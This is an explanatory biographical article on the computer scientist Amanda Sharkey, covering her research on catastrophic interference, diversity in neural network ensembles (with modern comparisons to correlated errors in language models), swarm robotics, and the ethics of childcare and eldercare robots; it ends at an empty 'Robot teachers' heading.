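# Amanda Sharkey: from neural network ensembles to robot ethics at Sheffield

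## Who is Amanda Sharkey, and how did she come to computer science?

Amanda Sharkey is a British computer scientist best known for her work on the ethics of robots, especially robots that look after older people and children. She trained in psychology and psycholinguistics, the study of how people understand and produce language, and spent most of her career in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Sheffield. Before turning to ethics, she worked on neural networks, mainly on how to combine several of them, and then on swarms of simple robots. She wrote much of this work with Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics in the same department, so citations by surname alone are ambiguous. In her own papers, "Sharkey 2008" and "Sharkey 2012a" refer to Noel's publications, while "Sharkey 2014" and "Sharkey 2017" refer to hers.

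### Education and posts

After a first degree in psychology, Sharkey held research posts at the University of Exeter, at the Cognitive Development Unit of Britain's Medical Research Council, and then at Yale and Stanford in the United States. She completed a PhD in psycholinguistics at the University of Essex in 1989, did research in neural computing at Exeter, and then moved to Sheffield. This outline comes from Aarhus University's *Amanda Sharkey*, a biography for a 2016 conference. By then she was a Senior Lecturer, roughly an associate professor in American terms, and a member of Sheffield Robotics, the University of Sheffield's robotics group.

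Her biographies don't say when she moved to Sheffield, but she was publishing from there by 1995. Her salaried post ended in 2018 or later. Aarhus University still listed her as Senior Lecturer in 2018, and the University of Sheffield now lists her among its academic visitors as an Honorary Academic, a title for people who keep a tie to a department without a salaried job there. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Robotics Members* gives her the same title.

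Sharkey has more than 90 publications, according to an older staff page at the University of Sheffield. An online bibliography of computer scientists lists only 45 under "Amanda J. C. Sharkey", from 1993 to 2022, and one of those, a 2014 article in the management journal *Organization Science*, seems to be by someone else with the same name. The shorter list still shows when her subjects changed. The entries up to 2003 are about neural networks, papers on robot swarms appear between 2006 and 2009, and most titles from 2011 on are about how people respond to robots and whether robots should do certain jobs at all.

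### Connectionism

Moving from psycholinguistics to a computer science department was a fairly short step. In the late 1980s, a psychologist studying how people read or recognise words could write a program to do the same thing and see whether it made the same mistakes. For a long time, such programs followed what Amanda Sharkey (2009), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Cognitive Modelling*, describes as the classical view that the mind works like a digital computer, storing information as strings of symbols and manipulating them by rules. On this view, how the brain physically carries out those rules does not matter much.

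Connectionism was the rival approach. It tries to explain human abilities with neural networks, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes as simplified models of the brain. A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total. Programmers don't give the network rules for a skill such as reading. Instead, what the network learns is stored in the weights of its connections. Thomas and McClelland (2025) explain in *Connectionist Models of Cognition* that this is where connectionism gets its name.

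The weights start out more or less arbitrary. Training consists of repeatedly giving the net an input, comparing its output with the correct one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, until the outputs are right. The usual method for working out how much to change each weight is backpropagation, which traces the error back from the output through the layers of units.

A neural net can get its training examples right by memorising them, so researchers hold back a separate set of examples, the test set, and try the trained net on those. Generalisation is how well the net handles inputs it was not trained on. If a net trained to pronounce a thousand written words can also pronounce most of a hundred new ones, it has learned something about spelling rather than just memorising the original words.

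Amanda dates the rise of connectionist models to 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published an edited work containing many of them. Researchers went on to model memory retrieval, vision and, above all, language, including word recognition, speech perception, language acquisition and acquired dyslexia. In those years a psycholinguist could move into neural computing and keep studying much the same questions. In 1995 Amanda and Noel wrote a handbook article on the connection between the two fields, "Cognitive modelling: psychology and connectionism".

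She returned to the theme alone in the 2009 article, this time less enthusiastically. She wrote that connectionism was "no longer in its prime", though its impact on the study of mind was still apparent. She was assessing neural nets as models of the mind, not their use in engineering.

### Catastrophic interference

Neural nets can forget in a very un-human way, which is one reason to doubt that they learn as people do. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the standard demonstration in 1989. French (1999) reviews it in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, along with a decade of attempts to prevent such forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen first trained a net on 17 "one's addition facts", such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it had learned them thoroughly. They then trained it on 17 "two's addition facts" and kept testing it on the old ones. Correct answers on the one's facts fell from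 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15.

When people learn new material, they forget old material more gradually than this. In a 1959 experiment that French describes, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then had to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually.

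A network small enough to work out by hand shows what goes wrong. It has two inputs and one output, which is the first input times a first weight plus the second input times a second weight. It has learned item A, that the output should be 1 when both inputs are 1, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. It is then trained only on item B, that the output should be 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The output for B starts at 0.5, which is too high. The second weight has no effect here because the second input is 0, so training lowers the first weight to 0. The network now gets B right, but its output for A, which it was not retrained on, has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

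A pair of weights that gets both items right does exist, namely 0 and 1, and training that alternates between A and B will find it. The next round on A splits the correction between the two weights and moves them to 0.25 and 0.75. The next round on B moves them to 0 and 0.75, and further rounds bring them gradually closer to 0 and 1. The damage comes from learning the items in blocks, with all the knowledge in one shared set of weights. French points out that this sharing also lets nets generalise, so one cannot simply remove it.

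In *An Analysis of Catastrophic Interference*, Sharkey and Sharkey (1995) used formal analysis and simulations to investigate why and when this happens. They studied nets that memorise sets of items one block after another and never see "negative" examples, meaning items marked as not belonging. They first concluded that interference can vanish entirely if the items all follow a rule the net can learn, rather than being arbitrary pairings, and if the net has seen either a representative sample or enough successive blocks. In the toy net, both items happen to fit the rule "copy the second input". Once the weights have reached 0 and 1, the net already gets any further item that fits the rule right, so there is no error to correct and earlier learning isn't overwritten.

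Second, they concluded that this cure creates a new problem, which they named catastrophic remembering. One common way to build a net that recognises what it has seen before is to train it to reproduce each input as its output, and to count an input as familiar if the copy is good. French explains that after enough items, such a net may have learned to copy any input. It then generalises perfectly but is useless as a memory, because every input looks familiar.

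The Sharkeys also considered nets in which each part of the task has its own small region of the space of possible inputs. These nets can tell old items from new, but new training easily disrupts them, which brings back catastrophic interference. Avoiding one of the two problems therefore tends to cause the other.

The Sharkeys did offer a solution, the Hebbian Autoassociative Recognition Memory, or HARM, which is formally guaranteed to avoid both problems. ("Hebbian" refers to the rule of strengthening connections between units that are active together.) By their own description, HARM is essentially a look-up table built out of a neural net, and it needs a lot of memory. They used it more modestly, as a yardstick for the other proposed solutions, which needed as much memory or more. That comparison is rather damaging, because neural nets were supposed to do better than a list.

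French called the paper one of the most complete analyses of the problem. Four years after its publication, he also thought that existing memory models based on copying offered no immediate solution to catastrophic remembering.

Progress on forgetting came largely from rehearsal, mixing old items in with the new ones, as in the alternating training above. In 1995 Anthony Robins found a version that works even when the old items are no longer available. He fed random inputs into the trained net, recorded the outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs into the new training. The pairs roughly reflect what the net had already learned.

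Much the same trick works on today's language models, which are also neural networks and still forget. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on four tasks with digits, one after another, starting with three-digit addition. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When the model first generated its own examples of the old tasks and then trained on them alongside the new task, the forgetting disappeared. It returned in models with little spare capacity. For example, a model with 6 million weights that had already trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English.

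This fits well with the point in the first half of the 1995 analysis that a net need not forget old material if it keeps training on a representative sample of it. It has little bearing on the second half, because Marek and colleagues measured how well the models still performed on old material, not whether they could distinguish it from new material.

### Working with Noel Sharkey

Noel worked in many of the same places. Aarhus University's *Noel Sharkey* lists research and teaching posts at Yale, Stanford, Essex, Exeter and Sheffield, where he took a chair in 1994 and is now an emeritus professor. He became known for his work in neural computing, and since 2006 he has researched the ethical, legal and human rights issues raised by robots. Much of this research concerns weapons, on which he has lobbied at the United Nations.

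The two also edited the same journal, *Connection Science*, which was a main outlet for connectionist research. Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Noel Sharkey* lists Noel as Editor-in-Chief, a post he held for 22 years according to AI Ecosystem's *Noel Sharkey*. Amanda was an editor and later an associate editor. The journal published six of the papers in her bibliography, including the analysis of catastrophic interference. French's good opinion of that analysis therefore counts for more, since he was writing from Liège and in a different journal.

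She collaborated with him but also did substantial work of her own. They wrote together on the 1995 papers, part of the research on combining nets, the early articles on robots for children and older people, and, in 2021, deception by social robots. She alone wrote the reviews of swarm robotics from 2006 and 2007 and the papers on the dignity of older people (2014), robot teachers (2016) and whether robots can be moral agents (2017). She also wrote alone on autonomous weapons in 2019, although they were the subject of his main campaign.

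They also worked together in public advocacy. In December 2015 more than 20 researchers launched the Foundation for Responsible Robotics to bring together the people who build robots and to advise on policy. Noel co-founded it with Aimee van Wynsberghe; he chaired its executive board and she was its president. Amanda was on the board by 2016. At the launch, Amanda objected that the British government's robotics strategy proposed heavy investment with "no mention of any joined up thinking or commissions on its societal impact". Parkin (2015) reported her remarks for the University of Sheffield in *Robot revolution raises urgent societal issues not yet addressed by policy*.

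## What did she find about combining neural networks?

A trained neural net usually gets some inputs wrong, and another net trained for the same job may get different ones wrong. From the mid-1990s Amanda worked on how to take advantage of this. Her 1996 review, *On Combining Artificial Neural Nets*, distinguishes two ways of combining nets. In an ensemble, every net does the whole task and their outputs are combined, for instance by majority vote. In a modular system, the nets divide the task between them. On a ship, three nets that all assess combustion in the same engine would be an ensemble, while one net for combustion and another for the cooling system would be modules. Modules can specialise, and they make the whole system easier to understand and change. But because no two modules do the same job, a majority vote can't correct one module's mistake. Amanda also edited a book covering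 both kinds of system, *Combining Artificial Neural Nets* (1999).

### Outvoting errors

The case for ensembles came partly from safety engineering, where a standard precaution against faulty parts is to install more than one. N-version programming does the same with software. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system takes the majority's answer. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, applied this idea to neural nets. (Redundancy comes up again in Amanda's work on robot swarms.)

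How much a vote helps depends on how often the nets err on the same inputs. Suppose three nets each err on 2% of inputs, and the vote counts as wrong whenever at least two of them err. If they err independently, the chance that exactly two err is 3 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98, and the chance that all three err is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, so the vote is wrong about 0.12% of the time. If they all err on the same inputs, the vote is wrong 2% of the time, which is no better than a single net. If no two ever err on the same input, the vote is never wrong, even though each net still errs on 2% of inputs.

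The Sharkeys use the term "coincident failure" for an input that two or more nets get wrong, and they call nets diverse to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Two nets with quite different weights are not diverse in this sense if they make the same mistakes.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that over a million test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The Sharkeys knew of this result but thought nets had an advantage, because training another one in a different way takes little effort and nets are arguably less likely than programmers to misunderstand the task in the same way.

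### Four levels of diversity

Sharkey and Sharkey defined four levels of diversity for ensembles, based on how their members fail on a given test set.

| Level | Failures on the test set | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No two nets fail on the same input | Always right |
| 2 | Some nets fail together, but more than half are right on every input | Always right |
| 3 | Half or more fail on some inputs, but at least one net is right on every input | Sometimes wrong |
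| 4 | Every net fails on some inputs | Wrong on at least those inputs |

Level 1 needs at least three nets, because with only two, a single failure leaves a tie. Level 2 needs at least five, so that three correct nets can outvote two that fail together.

The levels were also meant as a guide to combining the nets. At Levels 1 and 2, a simple majority vote is enough. At Level 3, at least one net always gives the right answer, so it may help to give some nets more weight than others. Removing nets can sometimes turn a Level 2 or Level 3 ensemble into a Level 1 ensemble. It can never move a Level 4 ensemble to a better level, because if every net gets an input wrong, so does every smaller group of them. A Level 4 ensemble can still be more accurate than a single net, as long as at least two of its nets each get something right that the other gets wrong.

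A better level doesn't always mean a more accurate vote, though. For example, two ensembles might each have three nets and be tested on four inputs. In the first ensemble, all the nets are right on one input, and a different pair fails on each of the other three. Some net is always right, so this ensemble is at Level 3, but the majority is right on only one input in four. In the second, all three nets fail on one input, and a different single net fails on each of the others. This ensemble is at Level 4, but the majority is right on three inputs in four. The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether at least one net is right on every input, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right.

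### What makes nets fail differently

Someone training a net can vary its initial weights, the number of units, the way the inputs are represented, and the training examples. The Sharkeys argued that the examples matter most. They thought training data usually leads a net to one particular guess about the underlying rule, so nets that have successfully learned the same data will tend to make the same guess, whatever their initial weights. In earlier experiments with a colleague, J. Neary, they had found that initial weights affected how quickly a net learned its examples and whether it learned them at all, but the nets that did learn them made the same errors on new inputs.

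They were also sceptical of making different training sets by repeatedly sampling from one pool of data, because two samples can easily lead to the same guess. Smaller samples tend to produce less accurate nets, and the more errors each net makes, the more likely those errors are to overlap. They preferred to change the kind of data each net receives, and tried two ways of doing this on a ship's diesel engine.

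### The diesel engine study

The Sharkeys and G. O. Chandroth, who first published the study in 1996, wanted to replace occasional inspections by a skilled marine engineer with a system that checks combustion on every engine cycle, since an undetected fault can quickly get worse and even cause a total breakdown. They used simulated data on the pressure and temperature inside the engine's cylinders. The nets had to classify each example as fuel injected too early, fuel injected too late, or ideal combustion.

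The researchers made nine training sets of 150 examples each, and kept 314 examples for a first test set and 100 for a second. They trained nets on pressure, on temperature and on both together, using each training set with nine sets of initial weights, for a total of 243 nets. On the first test set, the nets trained on pressure averaged 98.33% and the nets trained on temperature averaged 98.15%. The best pressure net scored 99.4%.

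They then measured how far the nets' errors coincided. A correlation of 1 means that two nets fail on exactly the same inputs, and a correlation near zero means that one net's failures say almost nothing about the other's. (For nets that rarely err, having no failures in common gives a value just below zero, such as -0.02, and not -1.)

| What differed between the nets | Correlation between their errors |
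|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Training set, all pressure data | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Type of sensor data | Three quarters within 0.05 of zero |

Some of the correlations in the last row were much higher, up to 0.77, but the highest involved nets trained on the combined data, which naturally have something in common with nets trained on temperature or pressure alone. No correlation between pressure nets and temperature nets was above 0.40.

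The researchers used these figures to pick three nets that were trained on different types of data and had no coincident failures on the first test set. Combined by majority vote, the three nets scored 100% on both test sets.

The second method needs only one type of data. The researchers distorted the inputs in different ways and trained a new net on each distorted version. They began with a pressure net that scored 99.3% on the first test set. For the first distortion, they trained another net to reproduce the pressure readings and used the activity of its middle layer as the new input. A net trained on this input scored 98.1%. For the second distortion, they passed the readings through a net with random, untrained weights, and a net trained on the result scored 95.7%. Both new nets were less accurate than the original, but no two of the three nets failed on the same example, so the majority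 was again right on every example in both test sets.

### How much the perfect scores show

The 100% on the first test set is weak evidence, since the researchers used that set to choose the ensembles. In the sensor method, they could form 729 trios with one net of each type, even ignoring initial weights. In the other method, they tried several distortions and kept two whose errors didn't overlap with the original net's or with each other's. A typical net made only about five errors in 314 examples. If three nets each made five errors at random places in the test set, there would be about a 78% chance that no two failed on the same example. With so many trios to choose from, the researchers would very likely have found one like this.

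The second test set is fairer, but small. A single net that is right 98.33% of the time has about a 19% chance of getting all 100 examples right, and one as good as the best pressure net has about a 55% chance. Even a system that errs on nearly 3% of inputs, which is worse than the average single net, would get a perfect score about one time in 20. The ensembles may well have been better than their members, but 100 examples are too few to show by how much. The correlations are better evidence. They were above 0.9 for different initial weights and roughly zero for most pairs of different sensors, a large difference that doesn't depend on which ensembles the researchers picked.

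The Sharkeys acknowledged that the measured level of diversity depends on which examples are in the test set. They said the test set must be representative and must not overlap with the training set, and that conventional software has the same problem of relying on tests. Their test and training examples came from the same simulator. They noted that the simulator's output was almost identical to a real engine's, but they didn't test the ensembles on a real engine.

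For safety-critical work, they thought that engineers should use neural nets only where nets outperform the alternatives, typically where the data are noisy and nobody can write down exact rules. Even there, nets should have a "subsidiary role", monitoring or diagnosing individual components such as fans, cooling systems or engine combustion rather than running the whole system. They also suggested adding a neural net to a set of conventional programs as one more voter, since it might fail in different ways.

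### Initial weights revisited

The claim that starting weights make little difference has not held up for larger nets. Deep ensembles, whose large nets differ only in their random starting weights, work well in practice. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) looked into why, mostly using nets that sort small photographs into ten classes. Nets with different starting weights were similarly accurate but made quite different predictions. Versions of a net taken from a single training run, or made by slightly altering one trained net, were much more alike.

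The engine nets may have had less room to differ because they nearly always got their three-class problem right, whereas the image nets had test accuracies between 64% and 90%. Fort and colleagues also found that the advantage of fresh starting weights over altering a trained net was greater on harder problems and with more powerful nets.

Later evidence better supports the 1997 ranking, which put data ahead of initial weights. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 image models, mostly of similar accuracy. Pairs that differed only in initial weights had the most similar errors. Errors differed more between models with different training settings, and progressively more with differences in net design, training objective and dataset. Two models with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5%, trained on very different data, reached 83.4% when combined.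 As with the distorted engine data, weaker models could also help a stronger one: adding models with accuracies of at most 77.4% to one with 82.9% raised accuracy to as much as 86.7%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the pairs with the most different errors tended to differ in training objective too.

The Sharkeys' doubts about resampling also look justified. Fort and colleagues cite earlier findings that an ensemble can perform worse when each net is trained on a random resample of the data than when the nets differ only in their initial weights.

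### Do language models fail together?

People now combine large language models for much the same reasons. They may take a vote among several models' answers to the same question, or use one model to check another's work. If the models make the same errors, the extra ones add little.

Large language models do share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This complicates the Sharkeys' point that accurate nets are less likely to have overlapping errors,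 because accurate models make fewer errors but the ones they make are more often the same.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports something similar for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Among the most capable models, the errors of models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The average correlation between these models and ones with openly available weights was only 0.07. The 0.42 is well within the range the Sharkeys got by training engine nets on different samples of the same pressure data. Overlapping training data is an obvious possible explanation, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

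Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) provide a clear modern case of Level 4 in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, and all 15 failed on the other five. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together, and models that got a question wrong did choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the models' average accuracy was only about 75%, so the vote beat the average by nearly ten percentage points. That makes it a success by the Sharkeys' standard, since they compared their ensembles with the average net. It fell short of the harder standard of the best member partly because it counted the weakest models' answers as much as the strongest models'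 answers.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, separates these two problems. In a pool of 15 models, a majority vote among three was on average less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. When Chen used models of similar accuracy on a hard set of questions, three different models beat three separate answers from the single best model by about 2.7 percentage points. Errors correlated at 0.80 between repeated answers from that model and at 0.42 between different models. The advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on a set of mathematics problems where the different models' errors were more alike.

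Chen also measured how often every model fails on the same question, which is what makes an ensemble Level 4. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). On 130 multiple-choice science questions, 52 models had no such shared failure. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, every model tested failed on the same ten, so lucky guesses can hide a weakness that all the models share.

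Correlations between pairs of models cannot show this. In both of the four-input ensembles described earlier, each net fails twice and each pair of nets has exactly one failure in common, but all three fail at once only in the second. Level 1 only requires that no pair fails together, so the Sharkeys' table of pairwise correlations was a sensible tool for finding Level 1 ensembles, but it would not have shown whether a larger ensemble was at Level 3 or Level 4.

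Language models have also made N-version programming much cheaper, since they can write the versions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that would have been produced if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the versions, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent failures. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

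Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the entry test and were run on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The Sharkeys had hoped neural nets would avoid shared misunderstandings of this kind.

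Even so, voting cut the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 times but which the other two programs in a group could usually outvote. No group of three failed more than 419 times.

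## How did she move from robot swarms to the ethics of care?

An ensemble can keep working when one net fails, because the others do the same job. Swarm robotics, which Amanda was writing about by 2006, also relies on spare members. It uses local rules and local communication, rather than a central controller, to control many simple robots. Its main model is the ant colony, which builds nests, finds food and raises its young with no ant in charge.

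Ants and robots can coordinate without sending each other messages. One changes the environment and another later responds to the change, which is known as stigmergy. Suppose several robots wander around a floor covered in loose discs. Each pushes any disc it runs into and lets go when it meets resistance, as it does at a pile. Piles tend to grow wherever they start, because the discs one robot leaves will also stop the next. The robots can do this without any record of where the piles are or any explicit goal of making them.

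In Amanda's account, many of the advantages of swarms come from having no central controller that could fail and stop everything, or bottleneck that all messages must pass through. If one robot breaks down, others can take over its work, and engineers can add new ones without recalibrating the rest. But robots that know only their immediate surroundings can end up in a deadlock, for instance when too many head for the same place and block each other. Engineers also find it hard to work out which local rules will produce the group behaviour they want. She thought the prospect of sending swarms to remote and inhospitable places outweighed these problems.

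### The living and the mechanical

In *Robots, insects and swarm intelligence* (2007), Amanda asked how far the comparison between robots and insects goes. She thought robots had been valuable as working models of insects, and that insects had been valuable as inspiration for robots. But she rejected "strong swarm intelligence". The phrase echoes "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.

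Strong swarm intelligence could mean that a group mind emerges from a swarm, but she denied that this happens in either insects or robots. It could also mean that behaviour emerges from a robot swarm in the same way as from a living one. She thought this was impossible in principle too, because of "the divide between the living and the purely mechanical".

The second denial is more surprising, because robots that follow the same local rules as ants and produce the same pattern would seem to produce it in the same way. Her sources include the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who define living things as systems that continually produce and maintain themselves. Ant colonies do this, whereas people have to build and repair robots. It isn't obvious why this difference should affect how discs end up in piles. The difference between living things and machines matters more in her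 later work on whether machines can care for people or be moral.

### The turn to ethics

Amanda's biographies give no reason for her change of subject, but she and Noel explained how they came to write about childcare robots. In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010), they say that "alarm bells started ringing" when these robots came up in Noel's regular discussions with the public. They then found that several companies were developing them.

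Noel had already raised the question on his own in *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (2008), an article in *Science*. By September 2009, when the blog Moral Machines (2009) carried a call for commentaries, *Interaction Studies* had accepted the couple's paper on robot nannies. Amanda's last papers on swarms date from the same year. There was some continuity, since she and Noel had written in 2006 about how readily people treat machines as if they were alive.

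### Robot nannies

In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), the Sharkeys asked what would happen to babies and preschool children if parents regularly left them with a robot. Companies in Japan and South Korea were already making robots that played with children and let parents watch them remotely. One website recommended its Hello Kitty robot to people without much time to stay with their child. The robots were still primitive. PaPeRo, one of the most advanced, got out of difficult conversations by joking or dancing. The Sharkeys were worried about robots as substitutes for parents, but had no objection to them as toys, in therapy or in science lessons.

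They first argued that children readily treat robots as companions. In one study they cite, preschoolers said much the same things about Sony's robot dog AIBO as about a stuffed dog, but they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot 39 times. In another, toddlers who spent five months with a humanoid robot at their day-care centre hugged and looked after it. When a robot called Kismet failed to speak to children, the children said it was deaf, shy or asleep. They still saw it as a possible friend even after researchers had shown them how it worked.

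The Sharkeys then turned to attachment, the lasting emotional bond between a baby and its main carer. Babies become securely attached to carers who notice what they need and respond promptly and appropriately. A robot might detect that a child is crying and put on a sympathetic face, but a good carer works out why and responds differently to a lost toy than to abuse. The Sharkeys didn't expect robots to be able to do this in the near future. They concluded that a child who depended on a robot would at best form an insecure attachment and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

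Nobody could ethically test this on children, so the evidence is indirect. In the 1950s Harry Harlow raised baby monkeys with artificial mothers. The monkeys clung to a cloth-covered mother even when a wire one fed them, and they explored more boldly when it was there. But they also rocked, clutched themselves and behaved abnormally towards other monkeys. The comparison with robots is loose, because a cloth mother does nothing. In a later experiment, monkeys whose cloth mother swung from the ceiling developed more normally than those whose mother stayed still, so a robot that moves and responds might do better still.

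The Sharkeys mention this result themselves. They accepted that a robot might be better than nothing in a place like the Romanian orphanages, where children had almost no human contact, but they worried that institutions short of money would use the same argument to avoid hiring staff.

They also thought robots could weaken children's legal protection. In a 2004 British case, two parents received two-year prison sentences for leaving their 16-month-old alone at home for up to three hours on about three occasions, although the child came to no physical harm. Neglect would be harder to prove if a robot had been watching the child and could have called the parents back within a couple of minutes. Emotional harm is even harder to prove because it can have many other causes.

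The journal published a set of commentaries with the paper. In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson agreed with many of the paper's points but thought it exaggerated the threat. Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt (2010) argued in *Strange carers* that children with part-time robot carers would probably still form their main bonds with people, and that the quality of human care would determine how the children developed.

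This is a good objection to worries about ordinary use, but it doesn't apply to near-exclusive care, which was the Sharkeys' main case. They had already said that a couple of hours a day with a robot was unlikely to do more harm than television. In their reply, they explained that they had chosen the extreme case on purpose, just as engineers test a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. That is a sensible way to find a hazard, but they left most of the working backwards to others, so parents can't learn from the paper how many hours are too many.

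Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse expected robots to become far more engaging than Harlow's wire mothers. The Sharkeys answered that this was part of the problem, because a more engaging robot could hold a child's attention for longer without being able to care for the child. David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić had found that children aged 5 to 15 soon realise a robot is less socially intelligent than a person. The Sharkeys replied that children can bond with a robot without thinking it socially competent.

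Bryson and another commentator, Blay Whitby, did persuade them that robot nannies would probably arrive by stealth. A company would sell a toy, and parents would discover that it kept their child busy. Because they worked long hours, they would gradually relax any limits they had set.

### Care of older people

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) had already argued that it is unethical even to try to replace older people's genuine social interaction with robots. Amanda and Noel were less strict in *Granny and the robots* (2012), which first appeared online in 2010. They listed six concerns but also described ways robots could help.

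| Concern | Example | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Less human contact | A family "visits" by remote-controlled robot and stops coming in person | Virtual visits relieve loneliness between real ones |
| Feeling like an object, without control | A robot lifts someone without asking | A robotic wheelchair comes when its owner calls |
| Loss of privacy | An operator looks round the flat before its owner is dressed | Medical staff can check on someone at home |
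| Loss of liberty | A robot takes fattening food away from someone | People can live safely at home for longer |
| Deception and infantilisation | Carers give someone a robotic baby doll | A robot pet gives people something to talk about |
| Control of the robot | Someone in a powered suit kicks a nurse | The suit makes a frail person mobile |

The Sharkeys gave the most evidence for the first concern. They cite a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago, in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Early dementia might also make people lonelier, so this study alone doesn't show that company protects against the disease. The Sharkeys also cite an experiment in which men reacted less strongly to stress when their best friend was with them.

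They were cautious about claims that robots can make up for missing company. In a 2008 study, spending time with an AIBO reduced loneliness among residents of long-term care homes as much as spending time with a real dog did. But the comparison group had no visits from either, and a person who came to chat might have done more good than the robot. The effect also might not last, as residents of one Japanese home lost interest in a talking robot after about a month.

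Human care can also be bad. The Sharkeys quote a woman who found her husband almost in tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry, as staff would have changed the sheets. The Sharkeys thought some people might prefer a robot's help with washing or using the toilet. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (2021) makes a related case for giving robots some care tasks, on the grounds that people's sense of dignity depends on how others interact with them.

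The Sharkeys wanted guidelines, and ideally laws, instead of a ban. These might limit how long someone can be alone with a robot, or require a robot to ask permission before moving anyone. Public opinion is divided. In a Eurobarometer survey, 60% of people wanted to ban robots from the care of children, elderly people and disabled people, while only 7% wanted to ban military robots. But when researchers asked 67 people about companion robots, 39 said they would buy one for an older relative. They were more concerned about cost and equal access than about the objections in the philosophical literature.

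### Dignity and capabilities

Amanda's *Robots and human dignity* (2014) opens with an old woman who has had no human visitors for days. A robot brings her a meal, tries to talk about the weather and encourages her to eat it all up. She then goes back to stroking her robot seal and tells it, "At least you give my life some meaning". The woman is fed and safe, but something is clearly wrong, and Amanda wanted an account of dignity that could explain what.

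People use the word "dignity" in conflicting ways. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying both appeal to it. People also say that nobody can take away a person's dignity, but that cruel treatment strips people of it. Several philosophers deal with this contradiction by distinguishing the dignity all humans always have from kinds that a person can gain or lose. Amanda thought the most relevant of these was Lennart Nordenfelt's "dignity of identity", people's respect for themselves as independent persons with a history and relationships. A robot that moves someone about like an object could damage it.

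For assessing robots, she preferred the capability approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. On this view, a life worthy of human dignity needs a threshold level of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

A capability is something a person is able to do or be, whether or not they choose to. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, has the capability to be well fed. Amanda asked whether robots would increase or reduce older people's access to these capabilities.

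Each capability has its own threshold, so plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. The robot with the tray helps the old woman's bodily health, but food and safety don't make up for having no visitors. A robotic wheelchair might help with several capabilities at once, for instance by taking her to see a friend.

It is less clear whether a robot's company counts as affiliation. If it does, the capability approach might require societies to provide robot friends for people who have nobody else, and some defenders of companion robots argue along these lines. If it doesn't, a robot can support affiliation only by bringing people together. Paro, the robot seal that Amanda also assessed with Natalie Wood in *The Paro seal robot*, seems able to do that. When researchers filmed care home residents with a Paro, the residents talked to each other more.

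Amanda herself thought that robots are poor substitutes for human company because they lack real compassion, empathy and understanding. Here she returned to the difference between living things and machines, a question she couldn't settle with Nussbaum's list. She also thought that Nussbaum's approach needed adapting to old age, with more empirical work. Older people may see threats that philosophers miss. For example, older adults living independently told researchers that they found the design of some robots patronising.

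### Robot teachers

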